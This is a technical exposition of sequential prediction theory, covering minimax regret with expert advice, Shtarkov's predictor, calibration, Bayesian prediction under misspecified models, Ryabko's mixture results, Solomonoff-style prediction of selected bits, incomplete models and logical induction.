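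An expert's total loss has a standard deviation of √n/2. For large N, the best of N independent experts typically has a total loss about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying these gives √((n/2) ln N), the same expression as the upper bound. The predictor's average regret over these random games is about this large, so at least one table of losses must cause at least the average regret.

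Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove a version of the lower bound for finite n and N that has the right constant in the limit. For 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest expert's loss is about 162 below the mean, so no algorithm can guarantee regret much less than 162, and exponential weights guarantees regret of at most 186.

### Exact answers for a few experts

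The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret any predictor can achieve. With few experts, it is well below the bound for exponential weights. Thomas Cover solved the case of two experts in the 1960s, and *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* gives his result as √(n/2π) plus a constant. Researchers now know the leading term for up to five experts. For 10,000 rounds, the values are as follows.

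| Experts | Minimax regret (leading term) | Bound for exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 69 | 90 |

Finding these values also requires finding the adversary's best strategy. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied games that end with a fixed probability δ after each round. For three experts, they found that an optimal adversary ranks the experts by their success so far, then makes either the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts right, with equal probability. They called this strategy COMB and conjectured that it is asymptotically optimal for any number of experts. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) confirmed the conjecture for four experts, but Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, gave strong computer evidence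 against it for five.

*An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the limiting form of the five-expert game. As the game gets longer, its rescaled value approaches the solution of a partial differential equation in the predictor's regrets to each expert. The derivatives of the solution give the probabilities with which the predictor should follow each expert. The adversary's best strategy is to choose with equal probability whether the first- and third-ranked experts are right or the other three are. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos, 2026) independently finds the same solution using a reflected random motion. For a known number of rounds n, *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) derives a regret of about 0.692√n.

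In the limiting equation for five experts, COMB is optimal only when the two leaders are tied and the third and fourth experts are tied. The game starts with all the experts tied, which meets this condition, so this result alone doesn't refute the conjecture. Calder and Drenska announce a proof for the actual game in a separate paper.

*On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that, with six or more experts, no fixed rule based only on the experts' ranks is optimal for the adversary in every position. The adversary's best choice must also depend on the sizes of the leads, and the exact regret remains unknown. If the game ends with probability δ after each round, the regret is 0.613/√δ for five experts and between 0.615/√δ and 0.706/√δ for six. The paper also reports a 2026 algorithm by Yang Cai and colleagues that doesn't need the game's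 length in advance. Its regret after t rounds is at most √((t/2) ln N) times a factor that approaches 1 as the number of experts, N, grows.

### Shtarkov's predictor for logarithmic loss

For logarithmic loss, Yuri Shtarkov found the exact minimax predictor in 1987. Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a string x of n symbols. Shtarkov's predictor gives x the probability

q(x) = maxᵢ Pᵢ(x) / C, where C = Σₓ maxᵢ Pᵢ(x)

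and the sum covers all strings of length n. Statisticians call q the normalised maximum likelihood distribution. Its regret on x is ln(maxᵢ Pᵢ(x)/q(x)), which equals ln C for every string. Any other predictor must give some string a lower probability than q does, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and its regret on that string exceeds ln C. So ln C is the minimax regret. The largest of N probabilities is at most their sum, so C is at most N and the regret is at most ln N.

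The formula also works for some infinite sets of experts, such as the set of all coin biases. With two tosses, C is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. The table compares Shtarkov's predictor with the rule that gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses.

| Two tosses | Probability under the best bias | Shtarkov's probability | Shtarkov's regret | The rule's probability | The rule's regret |
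|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.167 | 0.41 |

Two tails give the same values as two heads, and the order of heads and tails doesn't matter. Over 1,000 tosses, Shtarkov's regret is about 3.70 nats, while the rule's worst regret is 6.91 nats, which occurs when every toss gives the same result. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) relates such regret to data compression. Before rounding to whole bits, a code based on Shtarkov's predictor is about 5.3 bits longer than the best fixed-bias code chosen after seeing the tosses.

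Shtarkov's predictor requires more information than the mixture does. It requires n in advance, because the best probabilities depend on n. For example, it gives two heads a probability of 0.400 in a game of two tosses, but 0.397 at the start of a game of three. It also requires every expert's forecasts after every possible string, whereas the mixture uses only the forecasts made during the game. Computing C directly for 1,000 bits means adding 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, although for coins one can group the strings by their number of heads.

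### How randomisation gets past the diagonal construction

Suppose one expert always guesses 0 and another always guesses 1. If the predictor doesn't randomise, an adversary can work out its next guess and choose the other bit. After 10,000 rounds, the predictor has made 10,000 errors, but one of the two experts has made at most 5,000. Hutter notes that the original 1989 algorithm for expert advice guessed bits without randomising and necessarily made twice as many errors as the best expert.

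With exponential weights, the predictor's expected number of errors is at most 59 more than the better expert's, or at most 5,059 in total. The adversary can compute the probability of each guess but not the guess itself. If both guesses have probability one half, the predictor makes half an error on average whichever bit the adversary chooses. The adversary can cause more errors when the probabilities are uneven, but they become uneven only if one expert gets ahead. As that expert's lead grows, the predictor follows it more often and so benefits from its correct predictions.

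The diagonal construction still produces a sequence on which the predictor does no better than a coin toss. If the adversary always chooses the bit the predictor is less likely to guess, the predictor's expected number of errors in 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. With 1,024 experts, the regret bound then implies that every expert makes at least 4,814 errors on this sequence, so none does much better than the predictor.

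The random draws must be unpredictable to whatever produces the sequence. If a program generates the draws, as in most computers, the predictor and the generator together form a deterministic program, and an adversary that can run it can again make every guess wrong. Under logarithmic loss, the predictor doesn't need to randomise, because it can assign a probability of one half directly.

### Calibration on every sequence

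Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that randomisation also makes calibration possible on every sequence. As in the game with experts, the only condition is that each bit does not depend on the current random draw.

A short proof due to Sergiu Hart uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to finite zero-sum games where both players may randomise. In such a game, a player can guarantee the same result whether or not the opponent must reveal a strategy first.

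1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as forecasts. With T rounds, the game is then finite.
2. Suppose that the adversary reveals its strategy, which may be random. The forecaster can then compute the true probability of a 1 in each round and announce the nearest midpoint. This is off by at most 1/(2m), so rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the total calibration error.
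3. Chance adds some error too. If the forecaster uses a midpoint k times, the number of ones differs from its expected value by about ½√k or less on average. Over all m midpoints, this adds at most ½√(mT).
4. By the minimax theorem, some randomised forecasting strategy guarantees the same total without knowing the adversary's strategy.

For a million rounds and m = 100, the two parts are 5,000 each, so the expected error is at most 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. In general, choosing m close to the cube root of T gives the classical bound of order T^(2/3).

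Hart's proof shows that such a strategy exists but not how to find it efficiently. Foster later gave a simple method. The forecaster finds two neighbouring midpoints, such as 0.295 and 0.305, where the lower forecast has so far been too low and the upper one too high, and picks one of them at random. A 1 would worsen the lower forecast's record but improve the upper one's, and a 0 would do the reverse. The adversary must choose the bit without knowing which forecast was picked, so it can't keep making both records worse.

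The theorem also weakens calibration as evidence of skill, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test by using this method.

### From a true source to a comparison set

For logarithmic loss, the Bayesian theorem and the regret theorem give the same mixture the same bound, ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source in the Bayesian theorem and the weight of any expert on the list in the regret theorem. The regret theorem replaces the assumption that the list contains the true source with a choice of which experts to compare the predictor with.

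For single guesses, Hutter finds that his bound and those for expert advice have a similar structure, although the algorithms and proofs differ. His bound compares his predictor with all others, but only on average and only for sources in the class, whereas an expert algorithm's bound holds on any sequence but compares the algorithm only with its experts.

The difference matters when every hypothesis on a list is slightly wrong. If the list consists of 1,024 deterministic sequences, a Bayesian mixture eliminates each one at its first error and can no longer forecast once all of them are eliminated. With exponential weights, a sequence that is wrong in 1% of the rounds keeps most of its influence as long as the others do worse.

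A predictor with low regret can still make many errors if all the experts are bad. Suppose the best of 1,024 experts makes 4,900 errors in 10,000 rounds. The bound for exponential weights is then 5,086 errors, more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. A longer list may include a better expert and raises the regret bound only slightly, but the algorithm needs advice from every expert in every round. The theorem also assumes that the list is fixed at the start, so covering experts that join later takes a separate proof.

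Regret also scores every expert on the sequence that actually occurred. This comparison is fair if the forecasts don't affect events. But if a published forecast of a bank run helps cause one, an expert who forecast calm is scored as wrong, even though the run might not have happened if the predictor had followed that expert.

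## When the true source is outside the hypothesis class

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule that gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, and used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated sunrises as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, which they aren't. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, uses this example to point out that forecasters still commonly rely on models that are obviously wrong. Statisticians call a hypothesis class misspecified if the source isn't in it. A Bayesian mixture over such a class may still predict well, depending mainly on whether some hypothesis in it stays close to the source.

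### A hypothesis that stays close

Suppose that the source μ is outside the class, but that the relative entropy between μ and some hypothesis ν never exceeds c, however long the sequence. Hutter shows that the bound for mixtures then grows only by c. For any string x that μ can produce,

ln( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) = ln( μ(x)/ν(x) ) + ln( ν(x)/ξ(x) ).

On average over the strings that μ produces, the first term on the right is the relative entropy between μ and ν, which is at most c. The second term is at most ln(1/w) for every string, where w is the prior weight of ν, because the mixture ξ dominates ν. So

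Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w) + c.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 from the start, while the nearest hypothesis describes a coin that is fair for 100 tosses and has a bias of 0.7 afterwards. The mismatch adds 0.082 nats on each of the first 100 tosses and nothing later, so c is 8.2. If the hypothesis has weight 1/1024, the bound rises from 6.9 to 15.2 nats for any number of tosses.

A source may also be an average of several hypotheses without being one of them. For example, a single fair coin toss might decide which of two hypotheses generates the whole sequence. If each hypothesis has prior weight 1/1024, the mixture gives every string at least 1/512 of the probability that this source gives it, so the bound is ln 512, or 6.2 nats.

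### When the gap keeps growing

If the source differs from every hypothesis by at least a fixed amount in every round, c grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the weight in this case eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses. For independent draws, *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) identifies this set as the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the source.

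Even the hypothesis nearest the true source can predict badly. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a mixture of two coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, with equal prior weights. If the true probability is 0.6, the weight moves to the 0.8 coin. Forecasting 0.8 has an expected excess loss of 0.105 nats per toss, compared with only 0.020 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The mixture begins by forecasting 0.5, so its forecasts get worse as it sees more data. After 1,000 tosses its total excess loss is about 105 nats, compared with 20 for the constant forecast. This doesn't violate the regret bound for logarithmic loss, which guarantees only that the mixture will do nearly as well as the better of its two hypotheses.

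When the predictor must guess heads or tails, the hypothesis nearest the true source may not be the best one on the list. Suppose the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.45 and 0.95, and the true probability is again 0.6. Their relative entropies from the true source are 0.045 and 0.556, so the mixture settles on 0.45, predicts tails every time and is wrong in 60% of the rounds. Predicting with the other hypothesis would mean guessing heads every time and being wrong in 40%.

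Berk also found that the weights need not converge if several hypotheses are equally near the true source. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the mixture favours one hypothesis by roughly 10⁶⁰ to 1. The favoured hypothesis changes infinitely often, so the mixture's forecast keeps moving between about 0.2 and 0.8.

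Berk's result has conditions, and they matter more for large families of hypotheses. The usual condition is that the prior gives weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the one nearest the true source. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which this is not enough for the posterior weight to concentrate around that nearest hypothesis.

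### A failure in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen produced such a failure with an ordinary statistical model. Each data point in their main experiment has 50 inputs and one output. With probability 1/2, the inputs and output are all zero. Otherwise, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The hypotheses are linear models that use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50. They all assume the same noise variance at every point, which is false because half of the points have no noise. The nearest hypothesis still has the right four coefficients, so it predicts the output as well as possible.

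Averaged over 30 runs, the mixture's squared error was about three times the optimum for the first 100 points. Its weight went to models with too many inputs, and its estimate of its error was too low. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 inputs. When all points had the same noise, the mixture did very well with either number of inputs.

Its logarithmic loss was good throughout. Many of the complex models predict nearly zero at the noiseless points, but their predictions differ from one another elsewhere. The average of these models is therefore narrow at the noiseless points and wide at the others, like the true distribution and unlike any single hypothesis. If a single linear model has nearly minimal logarithmic loss, it also has nearly minimal squared error, but an average of different models may not.

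Grünwald and van Ommen propose to fix this by updating more slowly. They multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the new data, raised to a power η between 0 and 1. This η is the learning rate from exponential weights. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each of a range of values, one version draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, computes its expected logarithmic loss on each new point, and adds up these losses. It picks the η with the lowest total. Because this scores the hypotheses individually instead of scoring their averaged prediction, disagreement among them counts against a value of η.

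SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach a given error on the misspecified data as on the correctly specified data, which is expected when half of the points carry almost no information. On correctly specified data in the main experiment, it did slightly worse than standard updating. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method didn't work. An earlier proof by Grünwald covers SafeBayes only if the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to a data point is bounded, which isn't the case for normal distributions. Grünwald and van Ommen call the experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

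Slower updating doesn't help the mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins in the long run, because any fixed η above zero only delays its move to 0.8. The mixture would need more hypotheses, such as all the biases between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Mixtures for arbitrary sets of sources

Enlarging the class until it contains the source may make it uncountable, and then a mixture can't give every source a positive weight. Ryabko proves that a countable mixture is still enough. Let Lₙ(μ, ρ) be the expected total excess logarithmic loss, in bits, of a predictor ρ after n symbols from a source μ. The theorem covers any set C of sources over a finite alphabet and any predictor ρ. It states that some mixture ν of countably many members of C satisfies

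Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

for every source μ in C and every n. For a million symbols, 8 log₂ n is about 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. It follows that if any predictor's average excess loss goes to zero on every source in C, so does that of some countable mixture. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) had already proved this consequence. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) stresses that the mixture works for every source in the set, while many Bayesian theorems allow exceptions with prior probability zero.

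Suppose a coin has bias 1/√2 and the predictor is a mixture over all rational biases. The mixture excludes the true bias but includes biases arbitrarily close to it. If one of these has relative entropy ε per toss from the true bias and prior weight w, the mixture's expected excess log loss over n tosses is at most ε + ln(1/w)/n nats per toss. The second term vanishes as n grows, and ε can be made as small as we like by choosing a closer rational bias, so the excess per toss goes to zero even though the true bias is outside the class.

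The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the mixture, and the choice of weights can greatly affect the loss. Suppose hypothesis k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever, while the source produces only zeros. With weights proportional to 1/k², the mixture loses about 11 bits over the first 1,000 symbols. With weights 2^(−k), it loses 999 bits, almost as many as a predictor that always forecasts 0.5.

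A constant cannot replace the logarithmic term either. Ryabko shows this with the set of all binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on, taking the constant forecast 0.5 as ρ. In any mixture over this set, let r be the total weight of the sequences that have a 1 after round n. Only these sequences can contribute to the probabilities of the 2ⁿ strings of n + 1 bits that end in a 1, so those probabilities sum to at most r, and at least one of them is at most r/2ⁿ. The mixture's loss on that string is at least n + log₂(1/r) bits, while the constant forecast's loss is n + 1 bits. As n grows, r goes to zero, so the difference grows without limit, though possibly very slowly.

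### The same set used as experts

The result changes if C is a set of experts and the source can be anything. Ryabko proves that, for some set C, there is a predictor whose average regret against every member of C goes to zero whatever the source, but every Bayesian mixture over C, with any prior, has an average regret that stays above a fixed positive constant for some source.

His example uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Let p be 0.25, and take every sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches p at a certain rate. Each such sequence has its own expert, which gives 1 probability p and 0 probability 1 − p until the data first differ from its sequence, then predicts 2 forever. On its own sequence, the expert loses about 0.81 bits per symbol. A predictor that always uses these same probabilities for 1 and 0 does equally well on all these sequences.

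A mixture over the experts also loses these 0.81 bits per symbol, plus the bits needed to identify which expert's sequence is the true one. About 2^(0.81n) beginnings of length n are typical, so identifying the right one adds another 0.81 bits per symbol on average. The total of 1.62 bits is more than the 1.58 bits lost by giving all three symbols equal probability. Ryabko argues that expert-advice algorithms fail on this set for the same reason.

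If the experts themselves were the sources, prediction would be easy, because each would almost certainly depart from its special sequence early on and then produce 2s forever. Each expert is therefore useful only for predicting a sequence that it would almost never produce.

Any such set C must be uncountable, since a countable mixture's regret to a member with weight w is at most ln(1/w). The problem also arises for a well-known set, the stationary sources. Some predictor works whenever a stationary source generates the data, but Ryabko proves that no predictor has vanishing average regret against all stationary sources used as experts. For every binary sequence t, he constructs a stationary source that prints t from the beginning, restarts with probability 1/3 after each symbol, and prints a marker at each restart. On t, this source loses only log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits per symbol.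 A predictor with vanishing regret would therefore have to average at most about 0.58 bits per symbol on every binary sequence, but for every predictor the diagonal construction produces a sequence on which that predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol.

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the source, even if no predictor can make the average excess loss on that class go to zero. He also considers the intermediate assumption that the error of at least one predictor in the set goes to zero on the actual source. A mixture again achieves the best possible performance, but he proves this only in the limit.

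### Patterns in part of a sequence

A source may be too complex for any hypothesis to describe and still have simple features. Suppose every even bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while no program can compute the odd bits. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits, though no predictor can be expected to learn the odd ones. The bound for Solomonoff's predictor M does not guarantee that M will learn the even bits, because the bound requires a computable source.

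Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that for some sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. This happens because M gives probability to programs that print no further bits.

The proof builds strings after which M gives nearly all its probability to stopping. For a given n, a procedure starts with an empty string z and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation to M(zb) exceeds 2⁻ⁿ for some bit b, the procedure adds the opposite bit to z. Each step removes at least 2⁻ⁿ of the available probability, so the procedure eventually stops. The two one-bit continuations of z then have a combined probability of at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ under M. But a short program that contains n can run this procedure and print z, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), which shrinks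 only about as fast as 1/n². Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and write every bit twice.

The normalised version of M, which divides M's probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, does learn the pattern. In the theorem, f is a program that always halts and, after any string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often on a sequence and is always right, the normalised M's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 in the rounds where f predicts, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

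The proof compares programs that break the pattern with programs that continue it. One can use f to cut off a program's output at the first bit that breaks the pattern. This turns the program into a self-delimiting description of a finite string, so the wrong continuation has a probability of only about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the string so far. Programs that continue the pattern don't have to specify where the string ends, and M's probability for the string exceeds 2^(−K) by a factor that grows without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that this last step depends on an unpublished result for which they could not find a public proof.

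Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if a program of k bits can check the pattern, the normalised M's total squared error on the bits that the pattern determines is at most of order k⁴ · 4ᵏ. They don't know whether the exponential growth is necessary. For a program that labels inputs within a fixed computable time limit, they lower the bound to order k³ log⁴ k. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped that the total error without squaring might be at most proportional to the complexity of f, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov give a pattern for which it can be arbitrarily large.

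### Incomplete models

The copying rule describes only some aspects of a source. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a rule as the set of all sources that obey it. An incomplete model is a convex set of sources, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Another of Kosoy's examples requires only that each of three possible symbols always has a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

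Kosoy proves that for any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster that converges to every model the source belongs to. Convergence here means that, with probability 1, the distance between the forecast and a closed convex set of forecasts representing the model, given the data so far, goes to zero. The source may even react to the forecasts, as long as it obeys the model. The distance gives less weight to the distant future, so the result is weaker than merging of opinions, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

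The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true and the forecast violates it. A fixed-point theorem shows that there are always prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which also limits what each of them can win. The forecasts therefore can't keep violating a true model, because its gamblers would then win without limit. Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, an approach to assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

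Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, adds a rate for models that set a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of a 1 after each history. For example, a model may state that the chance of rain after a wet day is between 0.2 and 0.4 and make no claim about other days. The predictor is a variant of Solomonoff's that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it themselves. Let dₜ be the distance from the forecast to the permitted interval in round t. If the limits are computable and the source obeys them, then

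2 E[ Σₜ dₜ² ] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value under the source and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the limits or the source. If K(l, u) + C is 100 bits, the forecast is outside the interval by more than 0.1 in at most 3,466 rounds on average.

The proof has three steps.

1. Construct a second predictor that copies the first but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest limit.
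2. The second predictor is itself one of the first predictor's hypotheses, because programs with the oracle can compute the first predictor's forecasts. By dominance, its total logarithmic loss can be lower than the first predictor's by at most (K(l, u) + C) ln 2.
3. If the true probability is inside the interval, moving a forecast by dₜ to the nearest limit reduces the expected loss by at least 2dₜ². The sum of these reductions therefore can't exceed the limit in step 2.

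This argument doesn't work for M because its forecasts are only limit-computable, so the corrected predictor may not be among its hypotheses. The bound for the predictor with the oracle grows in proportion to the length of the model's description, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bound for the normalised M grows exponentially. Kusum's theorem also covers patterns that fix the probabilities of some bits instead of their values. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised M learns such patterns, which Kusum leaves open.

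## Logical induction: predicting under limited computation

A Bayesian mixture averages the forecasts of its hypotheses, so it needs a forecast from each one. One hypothesis may be that the data are the decimal digits of π from the billionth onwards. This hypothesis gives the next digit of π a probability of 1, but a predictor without time to compute that digit doesn't know which one it is. The theorems for mixtures don't account for this kind of ignorance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to mathematical statements before it can settle them, and gives an algorithm that meets it.

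Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this one, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

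One classic argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. If a person's betting odds break those laws, a bookmaker can construct a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the person loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also do this by knowing one mathematical fact that the person doesn't. Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells therefore called for weaker conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the argument by considering only betting strategies that a program can work out quickly.

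### Prices, proofs and traders

The criterion describes a market with four parts.

1. Every sentence φ of a formal language is an asset. One share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, … gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1 every day. The price Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n.
3. A theorem prover releases a growing finite set of sentences, Dₙ. For example, Dₙ may contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
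4. A trader supplies a strategy for each day, which turns the prices up to that day into orders to buy or sell shares. The orders must change continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, Garrabrant and colleagues use all the "worlds" that the theorem prover has not yet excluded. A world labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Let Hₙ be the trader's shares and cash after day n, and W(Hₙ) their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

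{ W(Hₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay below some fixed sum, while its possible gains have no limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, reached on day 9 in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10, the trader's profit is $0.50 for each day of trading, which grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the axioms never settle the sentence, the same strategy doesn't exploit the market, because its possible losses also grow without limit.

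A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the theorem prover releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ.

### One sentence and two traders

The algorithm sets prices at which the traders' orders cancel, and limits how much each trader can lose. To see how this moves a price, suppose that at price p, trader A orders 10(1 − p) shares of φ and trader B orders 10(0.2 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Each can lose at most $3. The theorem prover releases φ on day 2.

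| Day | Status of φ | Price | Shares that B sells to A | B's remaining budget if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | 0.60 | 4.00 | $1.40 |
| 2 | Proved | 0.63 | 3.74 | $0 |
| 3 | Proved | 1.00 | 0 | $0 |

On day 1, B sells shares for $2.40 that turn out to be worth $4, so it loses $1.60. On day 2, B's full order could lose more than the $1.40 it has left, so the algorithm scales the order down, and the orders cancel at a slightly higher price. By day 3 only A has money, and its order is zero only at a price of 1.

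If the theorem prover had refuted φ instead, A would have run out of money and the price would have stopped at 0.20, where B stops selling. Pushing the price to zero would take another trader that sells refuted sentences at any positive price. The full algorithm therefore includes every efficient trader.

### Why a logical inductor exists

The existence proof combines all these traders into one and then finds prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

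1. List every program together with every polynomial time limit. If a program produces no valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. This list includes every efficient trader.
2. Make a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. Scale down its orders whenever they could take its total loss above b in a world that the theorem prover hasn't excluded.
3. Add up all the versions, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n.
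4. If some efficient trader exploits the market, so does one of its budgeted versions, and the combined trader gets a fixed fraction of that version's gains. All the other versions together can lose it at most $2, the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. So the combined trader exploits the market too.
5. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. The rule is continuous because the strategies are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At these prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world.
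6. A program can search for rational prices so close to the fixed point that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain is then less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and by step 4 no efficient trader does.

Step 4 works like dominance in a Bayesian mixture, but the traders don't have to forecast anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without predicting whether φ is true.

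Step 5 would fail if trading strategies did not have to be continuous. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.50". If a trader buys χ below 0.50 and sells it at 0.50 or above, no price makes the orders cancel. A continuous strategy must place an order of zero at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells.

### Learning before the proofs arrive

Most properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion because an efficient trader could exploit the market if they failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least $0.20 each time and never holding more than one share.

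The limiting prices, P∞, obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute. A program that waits for proofs could also give theorems a limiting price of 1, so the more important results concern prices before a proof is available.

Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, all of them theorems. Then Pₙ(φₙ) goes to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow computation might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove that it always does. Let φₙ state that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. If running the computation on input n takes 2ⁿ days, the theorem prover would take about 10¹⁵ days to confirm φ₅₀. The price of φₙ on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If it kept falling below, say, 0.99, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and repeat this forever with only one share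 at risk at a time.

The total of the day-n prices for the outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n also approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which output is right. If the prices were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and later owe only $1.

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient strategy can use to predict them. If no such strategy can find places far out in the decimal digits of π where 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten, the probability the market assigns to a distant digit being 7 approaches 0.1. It can move away from 0.1 once the market has run long enough to determine that digit.

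The market's prices are calibrated in a qualified sense. Suppose we follow one sentence a day, each of which the axioms prove or disprove, and look at the days when the price is about 0.8. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 0.8, but it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a cluster share one unpredictable truth value. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for every sentence. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next cluster is false, that share falls to 10% or less. The average error still goes to zero on any selection of days sparse enough for an efficient program to learn each answer before the market prices the next selected sentence.

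### The limit and Solomonoff's predictor

A logical inductor can also predict observations. Add symbols b₁, b₂, … about which the axioms state nothing, and let them stand for the bits of a sequence. The limiting prices then give every finite string x a probability P∞(x), and for some constant C > 0,

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x),

where M is Solomonoff's predictor. By the usual argument from dominance, P∞ therefore has a finite expected total squared error on every computable source, with a bound only ln(1/C) above M's.

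M doesn't dominate P∞ in return, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic and M gives it probability zero. This difference is possible because P∞ is limit-computable but, unlike M, can't be approximated from below by any program.

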